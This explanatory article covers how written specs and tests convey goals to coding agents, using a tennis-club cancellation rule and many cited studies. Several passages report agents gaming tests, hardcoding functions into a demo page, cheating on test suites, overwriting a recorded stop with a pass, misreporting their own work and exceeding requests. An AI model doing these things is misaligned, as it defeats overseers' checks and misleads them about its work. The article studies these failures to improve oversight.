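Tests convey a goal more exactly than prose when someone can define the right result in advance, such as whether a late cancellation incurs a fee. They pass or fail consistently, and a later agent can run them without knowing the original conversation. But a test covers only the cases its author chose, and many goals have no result that a program could check. If an agent writes the tests, they may also repeat any misunderstanding it has of the goal.

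### From a sentence to a test

Suppose the tennis club's secretary writes, "Members can cancel free of charge up to a day before they play." Both of these programs fit that sentence:

```
# Program A: at least 24 hours' notice
fee = 0 if start - cancelled >= timedelta(hours=24) else COURT_FEE

# Program B: any time on an earlier day
fee = 0 if cancelled.date() < start.date() else COURT_FEE
```

The club's acceptance criterion decides between them by naming exact cases: for a court at 10:00 on Saturday, cancelling is free at 9:59 on Friday and costs the court fee at 10:01. To make the criterion executable, a developer or an agent writes the same times and results as code:

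```
def test_free_cancellation_ends_24_hours_before_start():
    start = datetime(2027, 5, 8, 10, 0)    # Saturday 10:00
    assert cancellation_fee(start, datetime(2027, 5, 7, 9, 59)) == 0
    assert cancellation_fee(start, datetime(2027, 5, 7, 10, 1)) == COURT_FEE
```

The test fails if either line that begins with `assert` is untrue.

| Member cancels | Program A | Program B | Test expects |
|---|---|---|---|
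| Friday 9:59 | Free | Free | Free |
| Friday 10:01 | Court fee | Free | Court fee |

Program B fails on the second line. If the committee had wanted program B, the secretary could have seen from the criterion that something was wrong without reading any code.

Such ambiguities are common in real requests. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of asking a model to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The resulting program could keep one 2 or remove both. *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex interpreted the signal-to-noise ratio range "SNR in [7,50]" differently, and that neither agent pointed out the ambiguity.

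### What a ready-made test is worth to an agent

An agent that reads the secretary's sentence next month might choose program B, even if this month's agent chose A. With the test in the repository, the new agent would see the failure and could correct its code before anyone looked at it.

Agents are good at this kind of correction. *TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that revises its code until a given set of tests passes. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 94.3% of the problems with the developers' tests and 68.0% with tests it wrote itself. Where all its own tests were valid, meaning that they failed before the correct fix and passed after it, it solved 93.3%. But the developers' tests also determined what counted as success, so in the first condition the system had already seen the tests it would be judged on. The results show that agents can satisfy the tests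 they receive, but not whether those tests express everything the user wants.

### The cost of a test and the cost of judging by hand

An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes a trade-off in how much to specify. A short prompt takes little effort at first, but someone must then review the result, explain what was wrong and check again. Where no test can show whether the software is right, a person must judge. Writing criteria and tests takes more effort at the start but reduces this later work.

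The article places the lowest total cost somewhere between the extremes, depending on the work:

- For a small, well-defined task, a goal, a few examples, some exclusions and acceptance criteria are usually enough.
- Predictable work, such as converting data, justifies more detail and executable tests.
- Exploratory work needs limits on what may happen more than exact results.
- Agents that pass work to each other need the most detail, because each treats the previous one's output as correct.

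This is an experienced practitioner's judgement, and the article gives no measurements of the time or effort involved. For the club, suppose that agreeing on the cancellation test takes 20 minutes and checking the rule by hand takes five. After four changes to the booking code, the test has saved as much time as it took to agree on. A page for one summer party may never change, so the volunteer might as well check it by eye.

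The article also counts reviewing the spec as extra work. If the spec is wrong and the agent follows it, the code can pass every check, which makes the mistake harder to trace.

### What tests leave out

The club's test covers two moments on one weekend. If the clocks go forward early on a Sunday and a member cancels that day's 10:00 court at 10:00 on Saturday, the notice is 24 hours by the clock but only 23 hours of actual time. A program could pass the test whether or not it charged the fee in this case.

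Even tests that run every branch of the code can miss mistakes. In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026), language models wrote formal conditions that a function's result must meet. Many of Claude 3.7's conditions passed hand-written tests with full branch coverage, but additional, automatically generated tests showed that 9.6% of those were wrong.

Tests can also draw an agent away from a part of the request that they don't cover. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild a data table as a library that other developers could use in their own software. The 222 tests ran against a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. In six runs without access to the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries that passed 148 to 189 tests. The agents had access to the tests in another 12 runs, and in the 11 where they ran them,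 their work passed 221 or 222.

However, in seven of those 11 runs, at least one of four core functions worked only because the agent had written it into the demonstration page. The library's version was unused or missing, although the instructions had asked for reusable parts. In one case, the researchers disabled the library's code for resizing columns, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. The test suite could have included that check from the start, so the wish for a reusable library was testable. The study covered only two agents and one task, so it can't show how often this happens.

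Other wishes are much harder to test. A program can check that the text on the booking page is at least a certain size, but not whether a 75-year-old member will understand the sentence about the fee. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, cites documentation quality as an example of a goal that automatic scoring handles badly.

In a later study, METR (2026) had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 changes written by AI. According to The Decoder, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor code quality and faults the tests had missed. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged.

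A test can also preserve a mistake. If the 24-hour deadline leaves courts empty on Saturday mornings, the club's test will still pass, and it will reject a program with a better deadline. Tests can also contain technical errors. OpenAI audited the problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, even though people had already checked the collection for quality. A club volunteer therefore can't assume that a failing test means the code is faulty.

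### When one misunderstanding passes every check

Suppose one agent writes the club's spec, then the code, then the tests, and takes "a day before" to mean any time on the previous day. It uses that reading in the spec and the code, and writes a test to check that cancelling on Friday at 23:00 is free. All the tests pass, because the spec, code and tests came from the same reading of the sentence.

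The error can spread in two ways. In the first, the agent looks at its own faulty code and assumes its behaviour is intended. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives a Java example in which the code compared two kinds of text object that can never be equal. The model treated the resulting bug as intended and wrote a test that required it.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect with five models on short Python problems. They collected faulty solutions, then had the models write tests either later in the same conversation or in a new one that contained only the task description. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description alone. Showing a model both the description and the code was hardly better than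 showing it the code alone. Prompting the models to reason step by step or to verify their tests did not remove the problem.

The researchers deliberately kept faults that were hard to find, and most of the models were small, so the low rates may not apply to today's best agents. The comparison still supports writing the tests first, or having an agent that hasn't seen the code write them.

In the second way, the misunderstanding comes from the sentence itself. A new agent or a different model may misread "a day before" just as the first agent did. *TestJack* (2026) notes that several models can misread a task in the same way. Only outside information, such as the secretary's answer about 10:01 on Friday, can correct this kind of error.

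### How good are the tests agents write?

A detailed spec removes much of the ambiguity, but agents still write weaker tests than you would expect from their code. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents detailed specs for 165 applications and asked for a complete set of tests, without showing them the code. It then ran the tests for each application on an average of 74 faulty versions, each with one requirement broken.

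| Model | Faulty versions caught | Tests that accept the correct program | Reference tests passed by the model's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |

Almost all the tests were correct, but they missed many requirements. In one application, a command had to accept several file paths. GPT-5.6 Sol tested it with only one, so a faulty version that ignored the second path still passed. The researchers made the faults narrow on purpose, so agents would presumably catch a larger share of ordinary bugs. Even so, a long list of passing tests is weak evidence that the code meets the whole spec.

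Agents also write tests that print values without checking them. Chen and Peng (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 5,000 runs and found that test files contained far more statements that print values than assertions. A printed value helps the agent during that session, but someone has to judge it again the next time the test runs.

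A test's quality depends heavily on what its author knows about the goal. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, had a model write tests for 30 faulty drafts of small functions. The request left out some special cases that a separate spec covered.

| What the model had when writing tests | Faulty drafts caught |
|---|---|
| The request, with advice to plan the tests first | 2 of 30 |
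| The request, with advice to test unusual inputs | 18 of 30 |
| The request and the spec as a paragraph | 27 of 30 |
| The request and the spec as a list, one test per rule | 30 of 30 |

Most of the benefit came from the content of the spec, and ordinary prose conveyed nearly all of it. When the researchers removed the rules about invalid inputs, the tests caught only 6 of the 30. They had designed the tasks so that the spec answered what the request left open, which favours the spec. But someone still has to write down the rule about cancellations before an agent can test it, so tests don't remove the need for prose.

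A rule in the spec also doesn't guarantee a useful test. When the spec required a size of at least 1, the model tested 0, which the code already rejected, and missed that the code accepted −1.

### When people write or approve the criteria

Users can correct an agent's interpretation of a goal without writing tests. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs, looks for an input for which they give different results and asks the user which result is right. For the club, it might ask whether cancelling a Saturday 10:00 court at 10:01 on Friday should be free. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The tasks were short benchmark problems. The method can also find an ambiguity only if the candidates differ, so if every candidate allows only members to play, TiCoder won't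 ask about guests.

In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach on a larger program. Their tool, Aporia, asks yes-or-no questions about a planned feature, keeps the answers in a list and turns each answer into a set of tests. Fourteen programmers each built one feature with Aporia and another with Claude Code, then described from memory what their program did. On average, 4.7% of the rules they described contradicted the code when they had used Aporia, compared with 12.1% when they had used Claude Code.

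The tests may not have caused much of this improvement. Participants rated the list of decisions 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness and the tests 3.3. They also made about three times as many decisions with Aporia, so being asked questions may have mattered most. The study didn't include a version with the questions but without the tests.

Even after a person has approved the tests, an agent can weaken or delete them to make its code pass. Han and colleagues checked 800 runs by hand and found seven in which their system had cheated on the tests, even though it had limited tools. *Introducing Consort* (Hartman, 2026) proposes a stricter arrangement in which a person approves the list of tests and the agent can't change them while it builds. Hartman's claim that this produces better code is a hypothesis that has yet to be tested.

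### Checks that fail unnoticed

Two case studies from late 2026 show what can go wrong with checks in everyday use. Abdo and Brom's November audit covered nine pieces of work in seven projects. After each group of tasks, the agent had to compare the changed files with those it was allowed to change, and stop if they didn't match. It reported unexpected changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped work in only four. Once, it recorded a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The stop stayed in the log only because the script edited the wrong line.

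Six of the 11 reports concerned changes by a file-syncing program, so some decisions to continue were harmless. In its most serious complaints about the documents, the reviewing agent cited subjective acceptance criteria 11 times and checks that nobody could run as written nine times. Abdo and Brom were the only users of their workflow, five of the nine pieces of work were books or research documents, and the agent kept the records itself. The audit therefore shows how an agent can get around its own checks, but not how often agents do so elsewhere.

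The October study by Ferris and Bonilla draws on two interviews and six months of records from the woman who built a healthcare platform with coding agents. Her checks covered 69 of the 84 items on four established security lists, which she had not consulted when she created the checks. This measures the topics covered and doesn't show that the platform was secure.

Some of her checks failed in ways that looked like success. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had produced a result, so it would have shown 100% if two of ten checks had crashed and the other eight had passed. A monitor wrongly flagged long-running work as a fault and kept trying to repair it, which disrupted the service. Evidence from one operator on one platform can't show how common such failures are, or whether her process prevented more faults than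 it caused.

She told the researchers, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." To find out whether a test worked, she recreated the fault and checked that the test failed. The club's volunteer could do the same by changing 24 hours to 12 in a copy of the code and running the tests. If they all still pass, none of them checks the deadline.

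## Can documents hold what programmers know about a program?

Documents can hold many of the facts and reasons that programmers know, but a reader may still fail to see how they apply to the next change. Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that nobody can write down the most important part of this knowledge. If he was right, a spec can describe what a coding agent should build, but no file can convey the understanding needed to maintain the program well through years of changes.

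### What Naur meant by a theory

Peter Naur, a computer scientist at Copenhagen University, thought the main product of programming was the knowledge programmers gain, and that code and documents were secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle.

Ryle distinguished doing something intelligently from having a theory of it. Someone may tell good jokes or fish well without being able to explain how. Someone with a theory of the activity can also explain it, answer questions about it and argue over it. Ryle denied that intelligent action consists of following rules, because people can follow a rule well or badly. If following it well required another rule, that rule would require a third, and so on without end.

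Naur thought that having a theory includes recognising where it applies. Someone who has Newton's theory of mechanics knows that force equals mass times acceleration, and also sees that this covers both pendulums and planets. He believed that no list of criteria could capture how people see the similarity between such cases, just as none could capture how they recognise a face or a tune.

A programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things that, according to Naur, go beyond anything in the documents.

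| What the programmer can do | Example from the tennis club |
|---|---|
| Explain how the program relates to the world it serves | The program stores the time of each cancellation because the club needs a day to find another player |
| Explain why each part is the way it is | One function works out every fee, so the page and the bill always agree |
| Fit a new demand into the existing program | A fee for guests belongs in that same function |

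Suppose the club starts charging for guests. A volunteer could add the charge to the fee function or write it directly into the booking page. Either way, members would see the same total and the tests would pass. But if the charge is in the page, the program calculates fees in two places, and the next person to change a fee may update only one of them. Naur thought programs decay through changes like this, each of which works on its own.

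### The compiler case

Naur's main evidence concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. Group A had written a good compiler, and group B wanted to adapt it to a slightly larger programming language and a different computer. Group B received the full documentation, including annotated code and written discussions of the design, and could ask group A for advice.

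Group B sent its plans to group A for review. In several major cases, group B had planned patches that would have ruined the compiler's design. The compiler already had features for such extensions, and the documentation discussed them at length, but group B had not used them. Group A saw the problem immediately and proposed simple solutions within the existing structure. With this help, group B built the compiler it wanted.

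Other programmers in group B's organisation then took over the compiler without group A's guidance. About 10 years later, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible but that a mass of additions had made it ineffective.

Naur concluded that a program lives only while a team that has its theory controls the changes. When that team dissolves, the program dies, even if it still runs and produces useful results. This becomes apparent when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. New programmers can learn the theory by working closely with people who have it, as a music student learns by playing under a teacher. Naur called it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documents alone, and advised a new team to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh.

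### A strong claim and a weak one

Naur argues that no document can convey a program's theory. His argument also supports a weaker claim, that the documents teams write in practice leave out most of that theory.

The compiler case supports only the weaker claim, and even that needs rewording. Group A's documents covered the features that group B missed. Group B may have read about them, but did not recognise that they suited the new task. The case therefore shows that one set of documents failed to convey a design to one group of readers. Documents that worked through a sample extension might have succeeded. Naur also doesn't say whether the later programmers, who did the lasting damage, read the documentation.

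His second case, a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories, has the same limits. Programmers who had worked on it for years diagnosed faults from memory and the annotated code, and could not think of any other document that would help them. Programmers at individual installations had been trained and had documentation, but they regularly misunderstood it, and the experts could easily correct them.

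The strong claim depends on Ryle's and Naur's view that people can't reduce judgements of similarity to rules. Even if they are right, this shows only that a document is not itself a theory. A reader may still build a theory from it, as physics students do from the worked examples in a textbook. Naur came close to admitting this when he warned that a team reviving a dead program might build a different theory from the original. A team that only needs to make safe changes could accept a different theory if it fits the code.

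### Writing down the reasons

Parnas and Clements (1986), in *A Rational Design Process*, blamed poor documentation on the way people write it. Programmers often write it near the end of a project, when they have worked with the system so long that they take its major decisions for granted. They record small details that they expect to forget, and newcomers can't follow the result. Many also write facts down in the order they think of them, so later readers can't find what they need.

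Their remedy was to write the documents that a perfectly rational designer would have produced. No real project is designed that rationally, partly because customers don't know exactly what they want before they see the software, and partly because designers learn things while coding that force them to backtrack. But readers want to understand the program, not retrace how it was designed. Mathematicians likewise publish a polished proof instead of their first attempt. After each change, the team should revise the documents as if the change had been part of the original design.

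As the one exception to this polishing, Parnas and Clements recorded every alternative they rejected, with the reasons, so that a maintainer could look them up years later.

As evidence, they describe a requirements document for the software of the A-7E, a US Navy aircraft. Years after the software entered service, testers still used the document to choose their tests, and people planning changes used it to describe what had to stay the same. Parnas helped to write the document, so their assessment is not independent. The document also covers what the software must do, whereas group B had misunderstood how a program worked inside.

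Many teams now write down their reasons in short decision records. Michael Nygard introduced the format in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). Each record is a text file of one or two pages, kept in the repository, that covers a single decision. *Architecture Decision Record* (2026) recommends listing the serious alternatives with their advantages and drawbacks, and any change in circumstances that should make the team reconsider. The club's record might look like this:

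```
Decision 4: Late cancellations cost the court fee
Status:       Accepted
Context:      The club needs about a day to find another player.
Decision:     Cancelling is free until 24 hours before the start.
Rejected:     12 hours. Few members look for a game that late.
Consequences: A member who falls ill overnight has to pay.
Reconsider:   If a waiting list starts filling courts within hours.
```

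If the committee reverses this decision, it writes a new record and marks the old one as superseded. Parnas and Clements would instead have rewritten the design documents to match the new rule. Teams using spec-driven tools face much the same choice between keeping records of changes and updating the spec itself.

Nygard justifies the format by arguing that a newcomer who doesn't know the reason for a decision can only accept it or change it blindly. A team that blindly accepts too many decisions becomes afraid to change anything, and Chakrabarti suspects the same happens with old rules in instruction files. A blind change can destroy something the decision protected. An agent asked to drop the late fee can use the record above to point out what the fee is for.

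The early evidence for decision records was thin. After about three months, all of the six to ten developers who had rotated through Cognitect's projects valued the context that the records gave them, but this doesn't show that they made better changes. A record also can't list every future request it is relevant to. Whoever adds the guest fee still has to realise that decision 4 applies, and group B failed at this kind of step.

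### Can an agent rebuild the theory in every session?

A coding agent starts each session with the code and the documents but no memory of building the program, a position Naur thought hopeless. The woman whose healthcare platform Ferris and Bonilla studied had her agent reread a project rulebook, the current task lists and files of reusable procedures every session. She told them, "That's how the lessons and unfinished work stick."

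Goedecke, in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, argues that agents do build working theories. Their logs show them guessing how a system works, testing the guess and revising it, and Goedecke doesn't believe that anyone could debug a million lines of code without doing so. Successful changes alone would be weaker evidence, because an agent might be matching the code to similar programs in its training data, or forming a local theory that is good enough until too many such changes pile up. Goedecke also considers it a serious weakness that agents must rebuild the theory from scratch each time.

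Dave (2025) takes the opposite view in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back*. Dave argues that people form theories by doing the work, while a language model only takes in the text the work produced, so any understanding it displays is an illusion. This objection applies better to a model's training than to an agent at work, because an agent that runs a program, finds its guess was wrong and tries another is doing some of the work itself. Whether the result is a theory in Ryle's sense remains a philosophical question, and Goedecke cares only whether the agent's answers and changes are right.

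Others reject Naur's view of written text. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues that because agents remember nothing between sessions, the theory must exist outside minds, mainly in code, which people can inspect and run. But agents' need for a written theory doesn't show that anyone can write one. The club's code, for example, contains the number 24 but not the committee's reason for choosing it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) relies more on prose. It draws on literate programming, in which programmers embed the code in an explanation written for readers, and on the view that well-composed natural language conveys a program's theory very effectively.

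codepoetics, in *Holding A Theory*, recalls at first taking Naur to mean that a program is the visible trace of its authors' theory. Naur meant no such thing, but the idea describes an agent's task well. The agent has to work back from traces in the code, its history and its documents to a theory that will support the next change.

The experiment by Yu and colleagues on design constraints nearly repeats the compiler case with agents. Agents often broke the relevant constraints even when they had them in writing. Like group B, an agent can have the right passage and not recognize what it requires for the code it is working on.

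### Who holds the theory when agents write everything?

If agents write both the code and the documents, a project may have plenty of text and nobody who understands it. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, distinguishes three problems that build up in a project and make later work harder:

- **Technical debt** is in the code, where shortcuts make changes difficult.
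- **Cognitive debt** is in the people, who no longer share an understanding of how the system works.
- **Intent debt** is in the documents, which lack the goals, constraints and reasons that people and agents need.

Storey describes a team of students building a product quickly. By week eight, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but the deeper problem was that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions, and they had not written the reasons down.

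Agents may reduce technical debt by tidying code and writing tests, while the other two debts grow faster. Intent debt is especially hard to reduce. A team can clean up code at any time, but the best time to record the reason for a decision is when someone makes it, and the reason may be impossible to recover later.

Storey warns that having an agent write the missing documents can produce the appearance of understanding without the substance. If the agent had picked 24 hours by itself and then written decision 4, the record would look the same, though nobody at the club had decided anything. Most spec files have only one recorded commit, so an invented reason could easily stay uncorrected.

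Good documents don't guarantee understanding either. In a later blog post, Storey (2026) compares missing documents to missing road signs, which matter most to a driver from out of town. But drivers also get lost when the road network has become too complicated, even if every sign is accurate.

Storey offers an argument and a classroom example but no measurements, and acknowledges practitioners who disagree. Some say a team can reconstruct whatever it needs to know. Others say people often don't need to understand the code, just as managers have always had to trust their staff.

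### What people understand after an agent has written the code

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understand code that an agent wrote for them. They gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. They randomly assigned each student one of two assistants, both running GPT-4.1. One was a coding agent that edited the student's files, and the other was a chatbot that couldn't see the code and offered only syntax help and generic snippets of up to five lines.

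The students then answered questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets shown in the questions. Finally, they had 20 minutes to add another way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. Everyone used the chatbot for this task. Only 16% had expected to have to extend their code.

Students with the agent finished the first task faster and met more of its requirements, but they understood less of the result.

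| Type of question | With the agent | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which names and elements are in your code? | 70.1% | 79.3% |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59.3% | 96.0% |
| What is this part for? | 63.0% | 86.0% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74.1% | 75.0% |

On the second type of question, guessing would give 50%, so students with the agent could barely recognise their own code. Knowing what a part of the code is for is much closer to what Naur meant by a theory than remembering its wording, and on that question the gap between the groups was 23 points. The groups did equally well at predicting the effect of a change. Those questions may have been too easy, or students with the agent may have understood how the website behaved without understanding its code.

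On the extension task, students who had used the agent scored only 3.8 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.71). Balepur and colleagues estimated where that difference came from:

```
better code to start from          +17.7 points
weaker understanding of the code   -20.4 points
other effects of the agent          +6.5 points
total                               +3.8 points (95% interval -16.3 to +23.9)
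```

The students had better code to build on but knew less about it, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. This breakdown is less certain than a direct comparison of the groups, because the researchers assigned the assistants at random but couldn't control how well each student understood the code. Diligence, for example, might have raised both a student's comprehension score and their result on the extension.

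The study also provides little evidence about specs and plans, because the students used neither. Someone who had worked out the rules in a spec might have understood more of the finished code. The way students reviewed edits gives a faint hint of this. The seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 77.7% on the questions, while the six who accepted changes by typing their next request averaged 61.5%. But these groups are tiny, and the students who went file by file already knew more about web programming.

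The students did the second task without the agent, which shows what they themselves had learned. In practice, a club volunteer would also have an agent for the next change, and a much better one than GPT-4.1.

The healthcare platform is an extreme example of relying on agents in this way. Its operator knew what the platform was for but had no software training. Agents could propose lessons for later sessions but kept only those she approved. No person held a theory of the code, so by Naur's definition the program had never been alive, yet agents kept changing it during the six months the records cover. This counts against his prediction that nobody can respond intelligently to new demands on such a program. But the decay of group B's compiler took about 10 years to come to light, and Ferris and Bonilla studied the platform's checks and records, not the structure of its code.

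Most developers will want to know more than she did, but not every line. Goedecke keeps a theory of the main components and how data moves between them, and leaves finer details to agents. Goedecke rejects about 80% of what the agents produce because it conflicts with that theory. Someone without a theory couldn't reject work for that reason. Goedecke also writes in *In defense of not understanding your codebase* that a partial understanding of a large system is the best anyone can achieve, with or without agents.

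Storey suggests that developers should regularly explain to each other code they did not write. Before asking an agent to add the guest fee, the club's volunteer could try telling the secretary where the program calculates fees and why it does so in only one place. A volunteer who can't do this would probably not notice if the agent put the new charge in the booking page.

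## How do written goals drift from what users want?

A written goal can stop matching what the user wants through implementation drift, through spec decay, or because the user's wishes change and nobody updates the document or the code. Comparing the document with the code can reveal drift and decay, but not a change in the user's wishes, because the document and the code still agree.

### Three things that should match

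At any given time, let W be what the user wants, D what the document states and C what the code does. For the tennis club's free cancellation deadline, they can differ like this:

| What happened | W | D | C | Do D and C differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing went wrong | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No |
| Implementation drift: the agent lets members cancel free until 12 hours before play | 24 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours | Yes |
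| Spec decay: the club moves to 48 hours and a volunteer changes only the code | 48 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours | Yes |
| The club wants 48 hours, but nobody has changed the spec or the code | 48 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No |

A check that compares only the spec and the code can't show which of them is wrong. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a login session expires after 30 minutes in the spec and after 60 in the code. The agent may have built the wrong number, or the team may have decided on 60 and changed only the code. The check gives the same result in both cases, so only someone who knows what the team decided can say which to correct.

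The spec and the code can also both be wrong. If the club wants 48 hours, the spec has 24 and the code has 12, a volunteer who changes the code to match the spec will satisfy the check but leave the club with the wrong rule.

The last row of the table can also describe a mistake made on the first day. If the secretary forgot about guests, or an agent misread the request and based the spec, code and tests on that misreading, D and C match each other but not what the club wanted. Comparing the files won't reveal this, because W isn't in any of them.

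### What developers object to in chat

Chat logs provide the largest body of evidence on how agents depart from what users want. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang et al., May 2026) studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. A language model picked out episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass discarded almost half for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

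| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke a constraint the developer had stated | 38.33% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| Misreported its own work, for example by claiming success too early | 22.58% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.56% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% |
| Ran a malformed or misdirected command | 2.87% |

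The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several labels.

Broken constraints resemble implementation drift, but the developer may have stated the constraint in chat rather than in a file. One developer asked for a minimal database change to let a column be empty, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. A model labelled the cause of 73.68% of the episodes with broken constraints as the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received, so clearer writing might not have prevented them.

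Misread intent often begins with a gap between W and D, as in the 44.10% of these episodes where the developer's request was underspecified.

Only 1,504 episodes (9.33%) had a visible resolution. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer explicitly corrected the agent. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. Self-correction looks so rare partly because mistakes that an agent fixed before the developer objected would not appear in the study's data.

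Most episodes only wasted developers' effort and reduced their trust, and just 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, but the share involving broken constraints grew. Newer agents and a changing mix of tools may both have contributed.

Chat logs can't show what developers did without commenting, such as rewriting the code themselves or discarding it. They also don't show how most episodes ended, because developers report failures more often than they confirm successes. The logs did not reveal the cause in 26.85% of episodes. The developers also chose to publish their logs, so they may differ from developers on private projects.

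A log also records only what someone mentions during a session. If, over the winter, the club's committee comes to prefer 48 hours, no message in the log shows when the spec became wrong.

### How files go out of date

A small change can affect many specs. If the club moves its deadline for free cancellation from 24 to 48 hours before play, the cancellation spec has to change. But a reminder email sent 24 hours before play would now arrive too late for members to cancel for free, and the waiting list might depend on the old deadline too. An agent could update the cancellation rule, pass its tests and leave the reminder and waiting-list specs out of date. In the repositories that Agarwal and colleagues studied, the median project had 19 specs to check for such connections, not counting OpenSpec's change records.

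Users also change their minds while the agent is working. The workflow that Abdo and Brom audited had no rule for accepting new requests once a round of coding had begun. Sometimes the agent wrote a numbered amendment to the task list for the users to approve, and sometimes it acted on the request directly, without an approved task. If the club's secretary typed "make it 48 hours" during coding, the agent could change the code correctly but leave the spec out of date.

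Old change records can also mislead agents, because they stay in the repository and look much like current requirements. In Agarwal and colleagues' sample, OpenSpec projects had 19,067 archived change specs and 6,644 living specs. An agent that searched the club's repository for "free cancellation" could find the record that introduced the 24-hour rule and miss the later record that replaced it. Agarwal and colleagues warn of this risk but did not measure how often this happens.

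Agents can also change the files that guide them. Zarzycki found that 52.7% of projects with agent instructions have rules about the instruction files themselves. Such rules aren't always followed. In Abdo and Brom's workflow, the agent was supposed to write to the project's memory file only in the final stage, but in one project it changed an entry during coding, at the users' request.

An agent's edit can make a mistake harder to find. Suppose the code wrongly allows free cancellation until 12 hours before play, and an agent notices that the spec gives 24. If the agent changes the spec to match the code, the two agree again and later checks will pass. The club still wants 24 hours, but it no longer has a document that shows this.

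### How many instruction files are contradictory or outdated?

*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 instruction files from popular projects. A language model flagged contradictory instructions in 28 files, and a researcher confirmed them in 16. In one confirmed case, an agent following the general guidelines would put new components in `packages/ui/components`, but the instructions for creating a component gave `packages/components`. Thirteen of the 16 files had at least 200 lines, compared with 42 of all 100, so contradictions seem to be more common in long files.

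Shanto and colleagues compared guidance across instruction files in different formats, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. They found that 83.9% of the pairs were equivalent or compatible, and none were explicitly contradictory. This need not conflict with the result from dos Santos and colleagues, who looked for contradictions within a single file.

Outdated references are easier to count, because a program can check whether a file or function still exists. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) checked 18,048 references that were valid when developers first committed the instruction file. Only 230 of them (1.3%) referred to something that had since disappeared from the code, but these were spread across 23.0% of the 356 repositories. When one of the researchers inspected 50 of the 230, only 32 were clearly outdated. The method also misses references that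 developers added in later edits, so the true share of affected repositories could be higher or lower than 23%.

A larger study, *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026), checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders. An estimated 2.2% were wrong, about the same rate as in the same projects' READMEs (3.5%). Slightly more than half of the errors had been there from the start. For example, some files described folders that developers had planned but never created.

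Rules about how parts of a program may depend on each other matched the code less often. Of 184 such rules, 33 (18%) were already broken when they were written, mostly by older code. One project's file read, "Do not import MUI; we are actively removing it", when the code still imported MUI, a library of interface components, in 132 places; 74 remained by the time of the study. Here D and C differ because the team wrote down what it wanted before the code matched it, so changing the document to fit the code would be a mistake.

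These studies check only what a program can look up, such as whether a file or folder exists, so they can't check an instruction like a 24-hour deadline. Studies of how often developers edit their instruction files cover more of the content but give weaker evidence of drift. Dos Santos and colleagues found that 24 of their 100 files had never changed after the first commit, although work on all 24 projects had continued. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, cite a figure of 73.8% for company repositories. But an old file can still be correct, and only asking the team can show whether it matches what they want.

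### What agents do with an outdated instruction

Agents usually follow an outdated rule even when the code contradicts it. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention, such as a way of reporting progress, and all the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each. In 160 runs, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the file and 4.2% followed the code.

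Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rarely mentioned it, and in 20 of 80 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Xu and Wu suggest that the agents followed the file over the code because the harness delivers the file as an instruction, whereas the code arrives as tool output, which models learn to give less authority.

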